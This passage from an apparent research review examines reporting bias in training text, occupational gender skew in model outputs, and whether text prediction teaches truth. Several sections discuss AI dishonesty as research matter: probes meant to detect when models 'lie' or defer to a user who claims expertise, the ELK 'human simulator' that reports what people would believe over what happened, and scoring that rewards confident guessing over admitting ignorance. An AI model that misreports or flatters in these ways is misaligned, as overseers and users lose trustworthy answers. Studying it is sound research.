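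The models were therefore more accurate than the web counts for breathing and less accurate for murder. Over all 20 items, the models diverged further from reality than the counts did, with scores of 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, compared with 2.94 for the counts (zero would be a perfect match). Shwartz and Choi conclude that models partly overcome reporting bias but also amplify it for rare events. The first conclusion is safer than the second, because the web counts did not come from the models' own training text, and a model's score for the next word is not an estimate of how often an action occurs.

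Colours allow a cleaner comparison between text and the world. In Google's collection of books, the phrase "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people to rate how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours. Books named a colour in 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20.3% of mentions of objects that could be any colour, such as cars. The colours that GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT predicted for each object matched the counts in books more closely than they matched people's ratings, with average correlations of about 0.63 for the books and 0.40 to 0.43 for the ratings.

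That result does not extend to all language models. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) reports that much larger models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, matched human judgements of typical colours more closely. A model may learn the usual colour of a banana from descriptions of ripening, shopping or paint, even if "green banana" appears more often than "yellow banana". Reporting bias in a simple count therefore does not prove that a model has the same bias.

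Recent work on models that process images and text gives stronger evidence that more data alone may not make up for what people choose to leave out. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, observe that people caption a photograph "at the game today!" rather than counting the 37 people in it. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of two billion captioned images from the web, use phrases such as "left of" to describe positions visible in the picture. They tested 32 versions of the OpenCLIP model, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion of these images. More computation did not improve the models' understanding of position or of "before" and "after". It improved counting, but so slowly that matching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

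Adding captions translated from other languages did not help either. Captions written by GPT-4 had the same omissions, so synthetic training text can pass the bias on. Some proprietary models did much better. OpenAI's o1 got 98% of the questions about position right, though only 65% of those about negation, such as choosing the caption that correctly states what an object is not. The training data for these proprietary models is not public, so it is unclear from the results whether they learned from more data or from data that developers collected to fill the gaps.

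Language models can also fail at common sense because they don't apply knowledge they have. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on everyday problems in which prominent but irrelevant numbers distracted from an unstated requirement, such as the need to have the car at the car wash. The models often missed the requirement. But in many of the cases examined further, they produced the relevant knowledge once the misleading framing was removed. Missing knowledge did not explain these errors, because either the training text had included it or the models had worked it out anyway.

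### Three frequencies for one occupation

Studies of gender and work show why it matters whether a model is supposed to match the frequency in the world, the frequency in text, or a desired frequency. Suppose that 90% of the nurses in a country are women. Writers specify a nurse's gender more often when the nurse is a man, so women make up only 75% of the nurses whose gender they specify. A publisher of children's books wants 50% of the nurses in its stories to be women.

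Each figure suits a different task. A program that predicts the next word in a news story should use 75%. Gordon and Van Durme note that a program that analyses grammar needs data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow", not how often cats meow. If a user asks what share of nurses are women, the true answer is 90%. A model can give that answer and still write stories to the publisher's specification, because a story about a male nurse isn't a claim about the workforce.

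Kirk and colleagues had the smallest version of GPT-2 complete 396,000 sentences, such as "The woman works as a", and compared the jobs it named with 2019 US labour statistics. The share of women in individual occupations was fairly close to reality, with a rank correlation of 0.63, but the differences between occupations were smaller in GPT-2's output than in the statistics. GPT-2's share of women was on average 8.7 percentage points too high in jobs where fewer than a quarter of workers are women, and 6.5 points too low in jobs where more than three-quarters are.

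The same data matches reality much less closely when it is grouped by gender instead of by occupation. GPT-2 gave 11% of women the job of nurse, compared with about 4% in reality, and its five most common jobs for women covered 41% of them instead of 17%. A model can therefore be nearly right about the share of nurses who are women while greatly overstating the share of women who are nurses. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the moderate gender shares within occupations might come from text that overreports exceptions, such as male nurses, but this is a guess because they did not count such cases in the training text. They leave open whether a model should reflect the existing distribution of jobs or correct for it.

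Later models depart from the labour statistics in different directions. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), ten models wrote stories about people in 106 occupations. Women were the characters in at least 80% of the stories for 35 occupations, and men for five. Every model produced a smaller share of men than either the US workforce or people's stereotypes would suggest. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), models invented profiles of workers in 41 occupations, and their share of women was 6.1 percentage points too low at the median occupation, where about 36% of workers are women. These models also exaggerated the differences between occupations, whereas GPT-2 had reduced them.

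The tasks and models differed, which may explain the disagreement. The exaggeration could also arise because post-trained models tend to concentrate on a single best answer. This could make nearly every invented nurse a woman even if the model had learned the correct percentage.

Image generators have a similar problem. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that women are 48% of US scientists but only 1% to 18% of the scientists that several versions of Stable Diffusion drew.

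These gaps between a model's output and the workforce could come from the training text, from how the model generalises or from post-training, so they don't by themselves show that the text was biased. Separating these causes also requires counts from the text. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares the output of the open model OLMo 3 with 2025 labour statistics and with the genders attached to occupations in about 2.1 million fine-tuning examples. This can test the influence of the fine-tuning text, but not of the much larger pre-training collection.

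### What it takes to correct the bias

Readers routinely allow for these biases. They know that people breathe far more often than they are murdered, even though the news reports murders and not breathing. In the banana example, a reader who knew that writers are ten times as likely to mention a banana's colour when it is green could divide the ten green mentions by 10, compare the result with the nine yellow mentions, and correctly conclude that 90% of the bananas are yellow. A model could make the same calculation.

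But nobody can infer the factor of 10 from the mentions alone, because they fit equally well with a world in which 47% of bananas are yellow and writers mention both colours equally often. In general, a count of mentions gives only the product of how often something happens and how readily people write about it. Similarly, Meng points out that everyone in a survey sample responded, so the sample contains no direct information about how responding depends on the answer. Pollsters could calculate ρ for 2016 only after the votes were counted. They often try to compensate by giving more weight to the kinds of people who seldom respond, but to do this they have to estimate each person's chance of responding, and a small error in a very low chance can produce an enormous weight.

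Measurements of the world can supply the missing information. The US government, for example, publishes figures on road and air accidents, and a model that has learned them can give the right crash rates however many news stories cover aeroplanes. Text can therefore contain the correction for its own bias, but only where somebody has measured the thing and written down the result. Pictures can also help. When Paik and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict colours, those using CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, reached a correlation of 0.64 with human ratings, compared with about 0.55 for models trained only on text.

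Another possibility is to use evidence from similar cases. Meng suggests using the response patterns in one election as a guide to the next. For text, this would mean using events whose true frequency is known to estimate how readily people write about similar events. But writers' habits may differ between cases that seem similar. Someone who used the mention rate for car crashes to estimate the number of aeroplane crashes would be wrong by a factor of about 18,000.

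Wording can also imply facts that a text doesn't state. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Gordon and Schubert used textual patterns to estimate how often people do everyday things. For example, "I hadn't slept in days" suggests that people usually sleep at least daily. Early language models could not make much use of such clues. When Shwartz and Choi added sentences about unmet expectations to a test of cause and effect, the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 model went from 61% to 60%, partly because the models handled negation badly.

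Developers can also ask people to include information they would normally leave out. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, two captions contained a negation and two described what happened before or after the scene. When the instructions asked for these details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Asking for one kind of information did not produce the others, so the developers had to know what was missing before they could request it.

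Each of the other departures requires different information: the date of a statement, the source it was copied from, or whether its author meant it as fact. Training documents contain some of this information in datelines, citations and genre labels. The prediction loss rewards a model for using these clues to predict what a document will say next, but does not directly reward it for using them to determine which statement is true.

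## Whether learning to predict text teaches a model what is true

Training rewards a model for predicting what documents contain, whether or not those documents are true. But facts influence what people write, often in documents that never state them, and a model that had worked out the facts could predict those documents better. Training a model to predict text can therefore indirectly teach it what is true. The model may still not state a fact it has learned, because the document it has to continue may get that fact wrong.

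### Facts as causes of text

Suppose a branch railway closed in 1964, but a much-copied article gives the year as 1966. Most pages that mention the closure repeat the mistake, but the closure also affected other writing. The timetable for 1965 leaves out the line, a bus company's minutes from that year discuss its new passengers, and a newspaper carries an advertisement for the old station building. A model that represents the correct year can predict all of these details from that one fact, so it will assign each of them a higher probability than a model that has learned only the popular date.

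Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, make a similar argument about video. They imagine a system that predicts what a security camera will show in a room containing a diamond. A thief might tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the theft. They argue that a model that accurately predicts this false picture must in some sense "know" about the tampering, because the tampering determines what the camera shows. Likewise, the best way to predict misleading text may be to represent both the facts and how writers distort them.

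The argument works only for facts that affect the text. Even a very capable model cannot recover from documents the details of a lunch that nobody wrote about. Even plentiful text can fit two opposite accounts of the facts. In the earlier example, authors who were right 40% of the time agreed with each other exactly as often as authors who were right 60% of the time. The effect on the text must also be large enough to matter in training. A fact that affects five documents in a collection of trillions of tokens hardly changes the average loss, and a model with limited capacity may reduce its loss more by storing something else.

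False beliefs also lead people to write text. The belief that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, for example, produces advice columns, jokes and worried questions to doctors. To predict this text, a model has to represent what people believe about knuckle cracking. Also representing what cracking does to the joints may improve its predictions only slightly.

### What the 100 documents support

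In the running example, a reader who assumed all 100 authors were independent and 60% reliable got odds of about 11 million to one in favour of yes.

Now suppose that the 70 yes documents all copied one source with a 60% chance of being right, while the 30 authors who answered no worked independently and each had an 80% chance. The 70 copies count as one answer, which multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Each no divides them by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The result is

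odds in favour of yes = 1.5 / 4³⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸

The reader should be almost certain that the answer is no. The text share of yes is 0.70 in both versions, but neither posterior is close to 0.70. To reach the right conclusion from the documents, a model would need to learn which ones are copies and how reliable each author is.

The prediction loss rewards part of this work. A model that gives yes a probability of 0.70 in every document has an average penalty of 0.611. If it can recognise the copies, it can give yes a probability of 1 in those and no a probability of 0.80 in the rest, which lowers the average penalty to 0.3 × −ln 0.80, or 0.067. But a model could get the same reduction by learning that copies of this article contain yes and other authors usually write no, without representing which answer is true. Representing the truth becomes useful when it connects many documents, for example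 if the same independent authors also tend to agree with timetables, measurements and court records on other subjects.

A model that has inferred that the answer is no should still predict yes when it continues a copy of the article. In the version with 100 independent authors, each author is right with a probability of 0.60, so a reader who is almost certain that the answer is yes should still expect the next author to write yes with a probability of only 0.60. A base model's false answer is therefore weak evidence that it has not learned the truth, and a model with perfect fidelity to the text would have to give such answers.

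### Mathematics with right and wrong answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether the prediction loss favours truth by training models on text in which right and wrong answers were equally common. The text contained step-by-step solutions to 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. In one version of the text, the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced the wrong answer to every problem of a given type, so the errors were consistent with each other.

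Researchers usually score such models by checking whether they give the correct solution a higher probability than one incorrect solution. Krestnikov shows that this comparison is biased. Consider a problem that can go wrong in ten ways, and a model that has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It might give the correct solution a probability of 0.50 and each error 0.05. The correct solution then beats any single error by ten to one, although the model does not favour correct solutions over incorrect ones as a group. Krestnikov therefore compares the correct solution with every error that the program writing the text could have produced:

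share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors]

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 0.5, no matter how many errors are possible. The table gives results for four model sizes. The last column covers only problems whose correct and incorrect solutions are the same length, because shorter strings tend to receive more probability.

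| Parameters | Random errors: correct solution beats one error | Random errors: share of correct solution | Consistent false rule: share of correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, and 59.4% on a second collection of problems from a different program. A model perfectly faithful to its training text would assign 50%, so the extra nine points measure how far this model departed from the text toward the truth. The pairwise test makes this preference look about four times as large.

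The low shares for the smaller models do not mean that they preferred errors, because small models assign some probability to wrong strings that never occurred in training. On a related set of arithmetic problems, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored 64.1% even when its training text contained no errors, compared with 99.7% for the largest model. The low shares could therefore hide a weak preference for correct solutions. In the second collection, a preference did appear from 12 million parameters upwards.

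The models showed no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule at any size. Krestnikov also tested real prose by replacing names throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs according to one fixed scheme, turning every "France" into "Japan". Models trained on an even mixture of original and altered paragraphs did not favour the originals. The one exception was in mathematics, where the correct answer scored 55.6% at the largest size against a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. Krestnikov has no established explanation for this.

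Frequency also mattered more when the errors were consistent. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80%, it did so in 90%. These comparisons are fair because the rule allows only one error per problem. With random errors, correct solutions kept an advantage even when outnumbered. When each correct solution appeared alongside four different errors, the model with 86 million parameters gave it 36.1% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the solutions. The 70 copies in the running example resemble the consistent errors, since they all contain the same wrong answer.

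#### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov then used models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters to test whether models disfavor random errors because they cannot predict them. Most versions of the training text drew on the same kind of errors, and Krestnikov scored them against the same list of about 17 possible errors per problem. The versions differed in how the one error in the text was selected.

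When the error was selected at random, the correct solution's share was 54.5% to 56.8%. It was similar, 53.2% to 56.1%, when a formula too complicated for the models to learn selected the error. The share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7% when the error depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern the models could learn. It was 47.6% to 49.2% when the error depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn. With a single consistent rule, which has only one possible error per problem, the share was about 50%.

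These results suggest that predictability matters, but they do not show that the models preferred the learnable falsehood. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had 65.1% of the probability when Krestnikov compared it only with the error that the digit selected. Its overall share fell below half because other errors on the list also received probability. That fall could reflect a shift towards the false system or less confidence in the correct arithmetic, and the saved results do not show which. The random and learnable texts also contained different problems.

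#### The withdrawn claims

The first version of Krestnikov's paper made the stronger claim that a model that compresses its training text should favor the truth, and should favor it more strongly when the false alternative is more complicated. The paper's reasoning was that a single system of correct rules generates all the true answers, whereas the model has to store unsystematic errors one by one.

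Two experiments appeared to support this, but only because they compared the correct solution with one error at a time. In the first, adding a second false rule to the text raised the correct solution's success rate in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%. Its share against all possible errors barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the added rule only split the false probability between two strings. In the second, Krestnikov increased the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against the one error in the text rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, while its share against all possible errors fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Here too, the models could not reliably predict which error would appear, so they spread probability across the possible errors and gave less to the one in the text.

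Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that correct answers do worse than chance against consistent errors, which turned out to be an effect of length, and that the preference for truth over random errors exists at every model size. Despite its title, the paper now treats compression only as a motivation for the experiments.

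The remaining evidence shows a modest preference against errors that a model cannot predict, in small models and mostly in formal mathematics. This gives some reason to expect training to discount scattered mistakes, such as misremembered dates, but no reason to expect it to discount a popular misconception, which people repeat in much the same form.

### Learning which writers are reliable

Krestnikov's texts gave no sign of who had written each solution, but real documents often contain such clues. A model that can recognise a reliable writer on one subject may be able to predict what that writer will say about another. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that models learn to separate truth from falsehood in this way. No single source is right about everything, but truthful sources may share features, such as a formal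 style or agreement on certain facts. They call a cluster of such sources a persona, and hypothesise that a model infers from the context which persona is writing and continues the text accordingly.

They tested part of this with a probe, a small classifier that makes predictions from the numbers a model computes while reading a text. They used it to predict whether the model Alpaca would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully, based only on Alpaca's processing of the question. The probe's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%, better than chance but far from reliable.

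The researchers then trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that were factually unrelated. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% afterwards. Training on false answers reduced the figure to 10%. Human raters gave lower figures but saw the same pattern. The improvement was too large to come from new facts, but it may partly reflect habits suited to the test, since "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the share of answers that human raters judged truthful only from 54% to 59%, a change within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

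Joshi and colleagues examined the role of the training text using artificial arithmetic data. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and each equation was labelled with the agent who wrote it. In one version, some agents were truthful about nearly every operator and others about almost none. Given examples of a new agent using three operators truthfully, a model also predicted truthful answers from that agent on a fourth. In another version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, and this generalisation failed. The model even predicted false answers from the most truthful new agent, because the most similar agent in the training text had been wrong about the fourth operator.

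Probes could read both the true and the false answer from the model's internal state, whichever agent was writing. For the true answer, they were right at least 92% of the time, compared with less than 48% for an unrelated control answer. This small model seems to represent both the truth and the common error, and the supposed author determines which one it outputs. If larger models work the same way, post-training could make a model more truthful by changing which answer it selects, without teaching it new facts.

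Models may also learn more from reliable sources. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), the researchers trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions that gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with other training documents that answered questions about the alias, and definitions with the unreliable tag contradicted them. They then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, without any accompanying questions. When they asked about the new aliases, the model's answers matched definitions with the reliable tag more often than those with the unreliable tag.

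The effect was small but statistically clear, and it was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. Tags could also override the evidence. When a tag was right about 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the generally reliable tag more than true ones with the generally unreliable tag. In a test that asked directly for the person behind an alias, definitions with a new tag did better than those with the reliable one. This result is still unexplained, so it is unclear exactly what the model had learned about the tags.

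All of these experiments used artificial data, and "reliable" meant consistent with the rest of the training text, the only kind of reliability a model can detect during training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model might learn to treat conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings as reliable if enough documents appear to support one another. Developers can avoid relying on this process by labelling sources themselves.

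### How a signal for truth can arise

Personas depend on features such as style. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show that a model can learn to separate true from false statements without such features, provided that false statements tend to occur together. They trained small networks on pairs of statements. Each statement linked a subject to an attribute, such as "the capital of France" to "Paris". In a fraction ρ of the pairs both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random.

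The benefit of recognising a false pair can be calculated. Let N be the number of possible attributes, and suppose that N is large and the network has memorised the correct ones. If it cannot tell whether a pair is true, the best it can do is to give the second correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest evenly. Its average penalty is then

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln[(1 − ρ)/N]

If it can tell from the first statement, it has no penalty on true pairs and ln N on random ones, for an average of (1 − ρ) ln N. The difference is

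−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The benefit is 0.69 when half the pairs are true and 0.056 when 99% are. Even the smaller benefit was enough for a network to develop an internal signal that separated true from false statements. With 99% true pairs, the network first memorised the correct attributes, within about 1,000 training steps, and predicted them even after a false first statement. The signal appeared abruptly at around 7,500 steps, and at about the same time the network became less confident in the memorised attribute after a false statement.

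The network produced the signal by comparing the attribute in the text with the one it had memorised. In a simplified version of the network that the researchers analysed mathematically, matching attributes partly cancel. A later step rescales the result to a fixed length, which amplifies what remains and makes the next prediction more confident. When the attributes differ, less cancels and the next prediction is less confident.

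Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model, showed signs of similar behaviour. It gave the correct ending of a factual sentence a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adjusting the model's internal state along the direction that separated true from false statements tended to raise that probability again.

It is less certain that falsehoods cluster in natural text. Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event was certain to have happened. About 2% of mentions described events that certainly had not happened, and two such mentions occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But an accurate report that a planned strike did not take place would also count. The figures show that articles differ in how often they describe things that did not happen, but they don't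 measure how often articles are wrong.

The most important limit of these experiments is that the "true" attribute is the one that usually accompanies the subject in the training text. In the running example, that would be "yes". A network of this kind could learn to treat a document that correctly answers "no" as unreliable, and become less confident about what the document is likely to say next.

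### What probes detect

Researchers can use probes to look for such signals in existing models. Early studies found that probes judged statements more accurately than the models' own answers did, and some researchers concluded that models "lie". *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined these disagreements in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two models that are now very old. GPT-J's answers to science exam questions were right 84.1% of the time, and a probe was right 88.6% of the time. On a set of factual claims, the figures were 50.4% and 71.0%.

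The probe was rarely confidently right when the model was confidently wrong, except on the set of factual claims. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration on questions the model answered confidently despite weak internal evidence. Each method also beat the other on some questions, and combining them raised GPT-J's accuracy on the science questions to 90.5%. The comparison somewhat favoured the probes, which had learned from many labelled examples while the models had seen none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its output became more accurate than the probe on two of the three sets of questions. A probe's success can therefore come partly from the correct answers it was trained on.

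Researchers have also disagreed about whether models have one general signal for truth or many separate ones. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) find both in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical behaviour. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

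A probe trained on statements such as the boiling point of water also tends to classify as true the statement that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, which is a problem for anyone who wants to detect literal truth. Shanahan had observed that a bare language model completes sentences about the Moon landing and about Frodo by the same operation, and the signal these probes pick up does not distinguish the two either. The signal could represent what is correct in the relevant context, which for a novel is whatever the novel contains.

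The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of dishonesty. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. On this second test, a probe that responded only to literal truth should score close to 0, and one that responded only to whether the model followed the instruction should score close to 1, so a score of about 0.55 fits neither.

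A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so a general signal exists, but that signal may not produce the model's answers. When the researchers adjusted a smaller Llama model along the general direction, the model became slightly worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, whereas most directions specific to one kind of statement made it slightly better. Post-training also changed the signals. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 at detecting deference to the user in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the post-trained version.

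Wording also affects how well probes distinguish true statements from false ones. If a model represented the truth of a claim independently of how people usually write it, a few typing errors should make little difference. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typing errors and stray punctuation, reordering the words as Yoda does in *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set, so a low score could not be explained by an old probe failing to transfer. Probes of Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 on simple factual statements before they were altered. Scores fell as the wording became less like ordinary training text, at similar rates for most of the ten models tested.

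The decline was just as steep for questions that the model answered correctly in a normal test. Topics that seemed better covered in the training text were not reliably more robust. Simple negation did not harm the main type of probe. Haller and colleagues conclude that models judge truth by superficial resemblance to their training text. That conclusion is probably too strong, because some of the decline may come from the model failing to understand garbled sentences or from mistakes in the automatic translations. But the results are evidence against a signal that depends only on the facts.

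Most statements in these tests cannot distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects what people commonly say. On the capital of France, for example, both would pick the same answer. TruthfulQA is more informative because its false answers are popular. Haller and colleagues' probes scored at least 0.75 on it before they altered the wording, so the probes evidently had access to some information beyond popularity. That information could have come from articles that debunk the misconceptions, the style of the correct answers, or any wider evidence the model had absorbed. One way to separate these explanations is to plant facts in the training text.

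### Searching for knowledge without an answer key

An answer key limits a probe to questions that people can already answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a method that does not need one, called contrast-consistent search. For each yes-or-no question, it creates one text that ends in "yes" and another that ends in "no". A probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for yes and p⁻ for no, and training adjusts the probe to minimise

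[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from assigning both a probability near 0.5. The hope was that few features of a model other than its knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can make both terms of the loss zero. For example, h could be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the first term [h − h]², which is zero. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is zero too. This probe has the lowest possible loss but contains no information about the answers.

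The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so the researchers also tested whether the method finds them. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the method's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes it produced identified the added word perfectly. When they instead added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than whether the review was positive or negative.

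In a subtler test, the prompt explained that Alice always misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer for those texts and the correct answer for others. Two simpler methods of searching without labels mostly avoided this mistake, though they had failed in the earlier tests with the added words and the stated opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have detected opinions as such. In the film test, for example, they might have detected only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt.

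*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attempts to remove distracting features before the search begins, which might help with "Banana" and "Shed". Beliefs are a harder problem, because a person who is wrong about arthritis can be as consistent as a doctor. That person thinks the claim is true and its negation false, which is the pattern the method looks for. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to contain many features of this kind, since predicting internet text requires representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. A search based on consistency alone cannot pick out the feature that matches the facts.

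### Reporting what is so and what people believe

Using an answer key avoids some of these difficulties but creates another, which is the main subject of *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In the diamond example, Christiano and colleagues suppose that developers add a "reporter" to the system that predicts the camera's pictures. The reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can label its answers only in simple cases, where they can see what happened, and the developers hope that it will generalise to cases where people cannot.

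Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's representation of events into terms people understand. If the predictor's calculations represent a theft hidden by a tampered camera, it answers that the diamond is gone. The *human simulator* infers what a person would conclude from seeing only the predicted video and the system's planned actions, and gives that answer. In the same case, it would answer that the diamond is safe.

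The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers on the simple cases and have identical losses, so the labels don't favour either one. Any mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong, a perfect human simulator agrees with all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator disagrees with 20.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* argues that a model rewarded for answers its questioner considers true could learn either to tell the truth or to say whatever the questioner already believes. The second may be easier for a language model to learn, because pre-training has already given it a lot of practice at predicting what people believe and write.

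In the running example, a model might represent three things: that the answer is no, that most documents say yes, and that the person asking probably expects yes. Labels from people who believe the copied article would teach it to answer yes. On questions where everyone is right, all three lead to the same answer, so labels would not show which one the model was reporting. To reward the truth specifically, the training data must include questions on which popular belief is wrong and the labeler knows it.

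## Training a model towards the facts

Developers can train a model towards the facts in two ways. After pre-training, they can reward it for correct answers, for admitting ignorance, or for stating how likely it is to be right. They can also relabel the training data so that a sentence in a document serves as evidence that somebody made a claim, not as an example to imitate. Companies already train assistants with rewards, but relabelling the data this way is still a proposal.

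### Rewards for answering and for abstaining

Demonstrations of good answers can teach a model to make things up. An annotator who knows an obscure person's birthday might give it in a demonstration, but if the model never learned the date, the example trains it to state one without any information. The forum post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* explains that to teach the model when to answer "I don't know", the annotator would also have to find out what the model has learned. The post adds that a model writing in the style of an expert may rely on details it made up earlier, because an expert's earlier sentences are usually good evidence about what comes next.

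Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because it scores the model's own attempts. The annotator supplies only the correct answers, and the model's success rate on similar questions determines whether answering them earns more reward than abstaining.

Whether a model scores higher by answering or abstaining depends on how many points each response gets. Suppose a correct answer gets 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering scores p on average, so the model does better by answering only if p is greater than t.

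A penalty for errors creates the same incentive. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, answering earns

p − (1 − p)L

on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold equals t when

L = t/(1 − t)

A credit of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, a credit of 0.75 to a penalty of 3, and a credit of 0.9 to a penalty of 9.

Most tests set t to zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, because some answer always has at least a small chance of being right. A guessed birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten influential tests they reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Its scoring instructions could still give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10 and a fair answer containing hallucinations 5 or 6.

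Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. If a correct answer scores 1, an incorrect answer 0 and an abstention t, the totals are 20.6 + 2.6t for o4-mini and 16.0 + 63.2t for GPT-5-mini, so GPT-5-mini leads once t exceeds 0.076. Ranking by accuracy is therefore right only for users whom a false answer harms less than about a twelfth as much as a true one helps.

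### Stating the scoring in the question

The right value of t depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, while inventing the weight limit of a lift could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but does not specify by how much. They propose *open rubrics*, which are questions that include an explanation of the scoring.

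When the rubric gave no credit for abstaining and included an instruction to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of the SimpleQA questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Its accuracy was therefore lower than o4-mini's in the ordinary test because it abstained more often, not because it had learned fewer of the answers.

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, a model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers ran this consistency check on four frontier models in February 2026. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check, followed by the score with it.

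| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Errors cost 1 point, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
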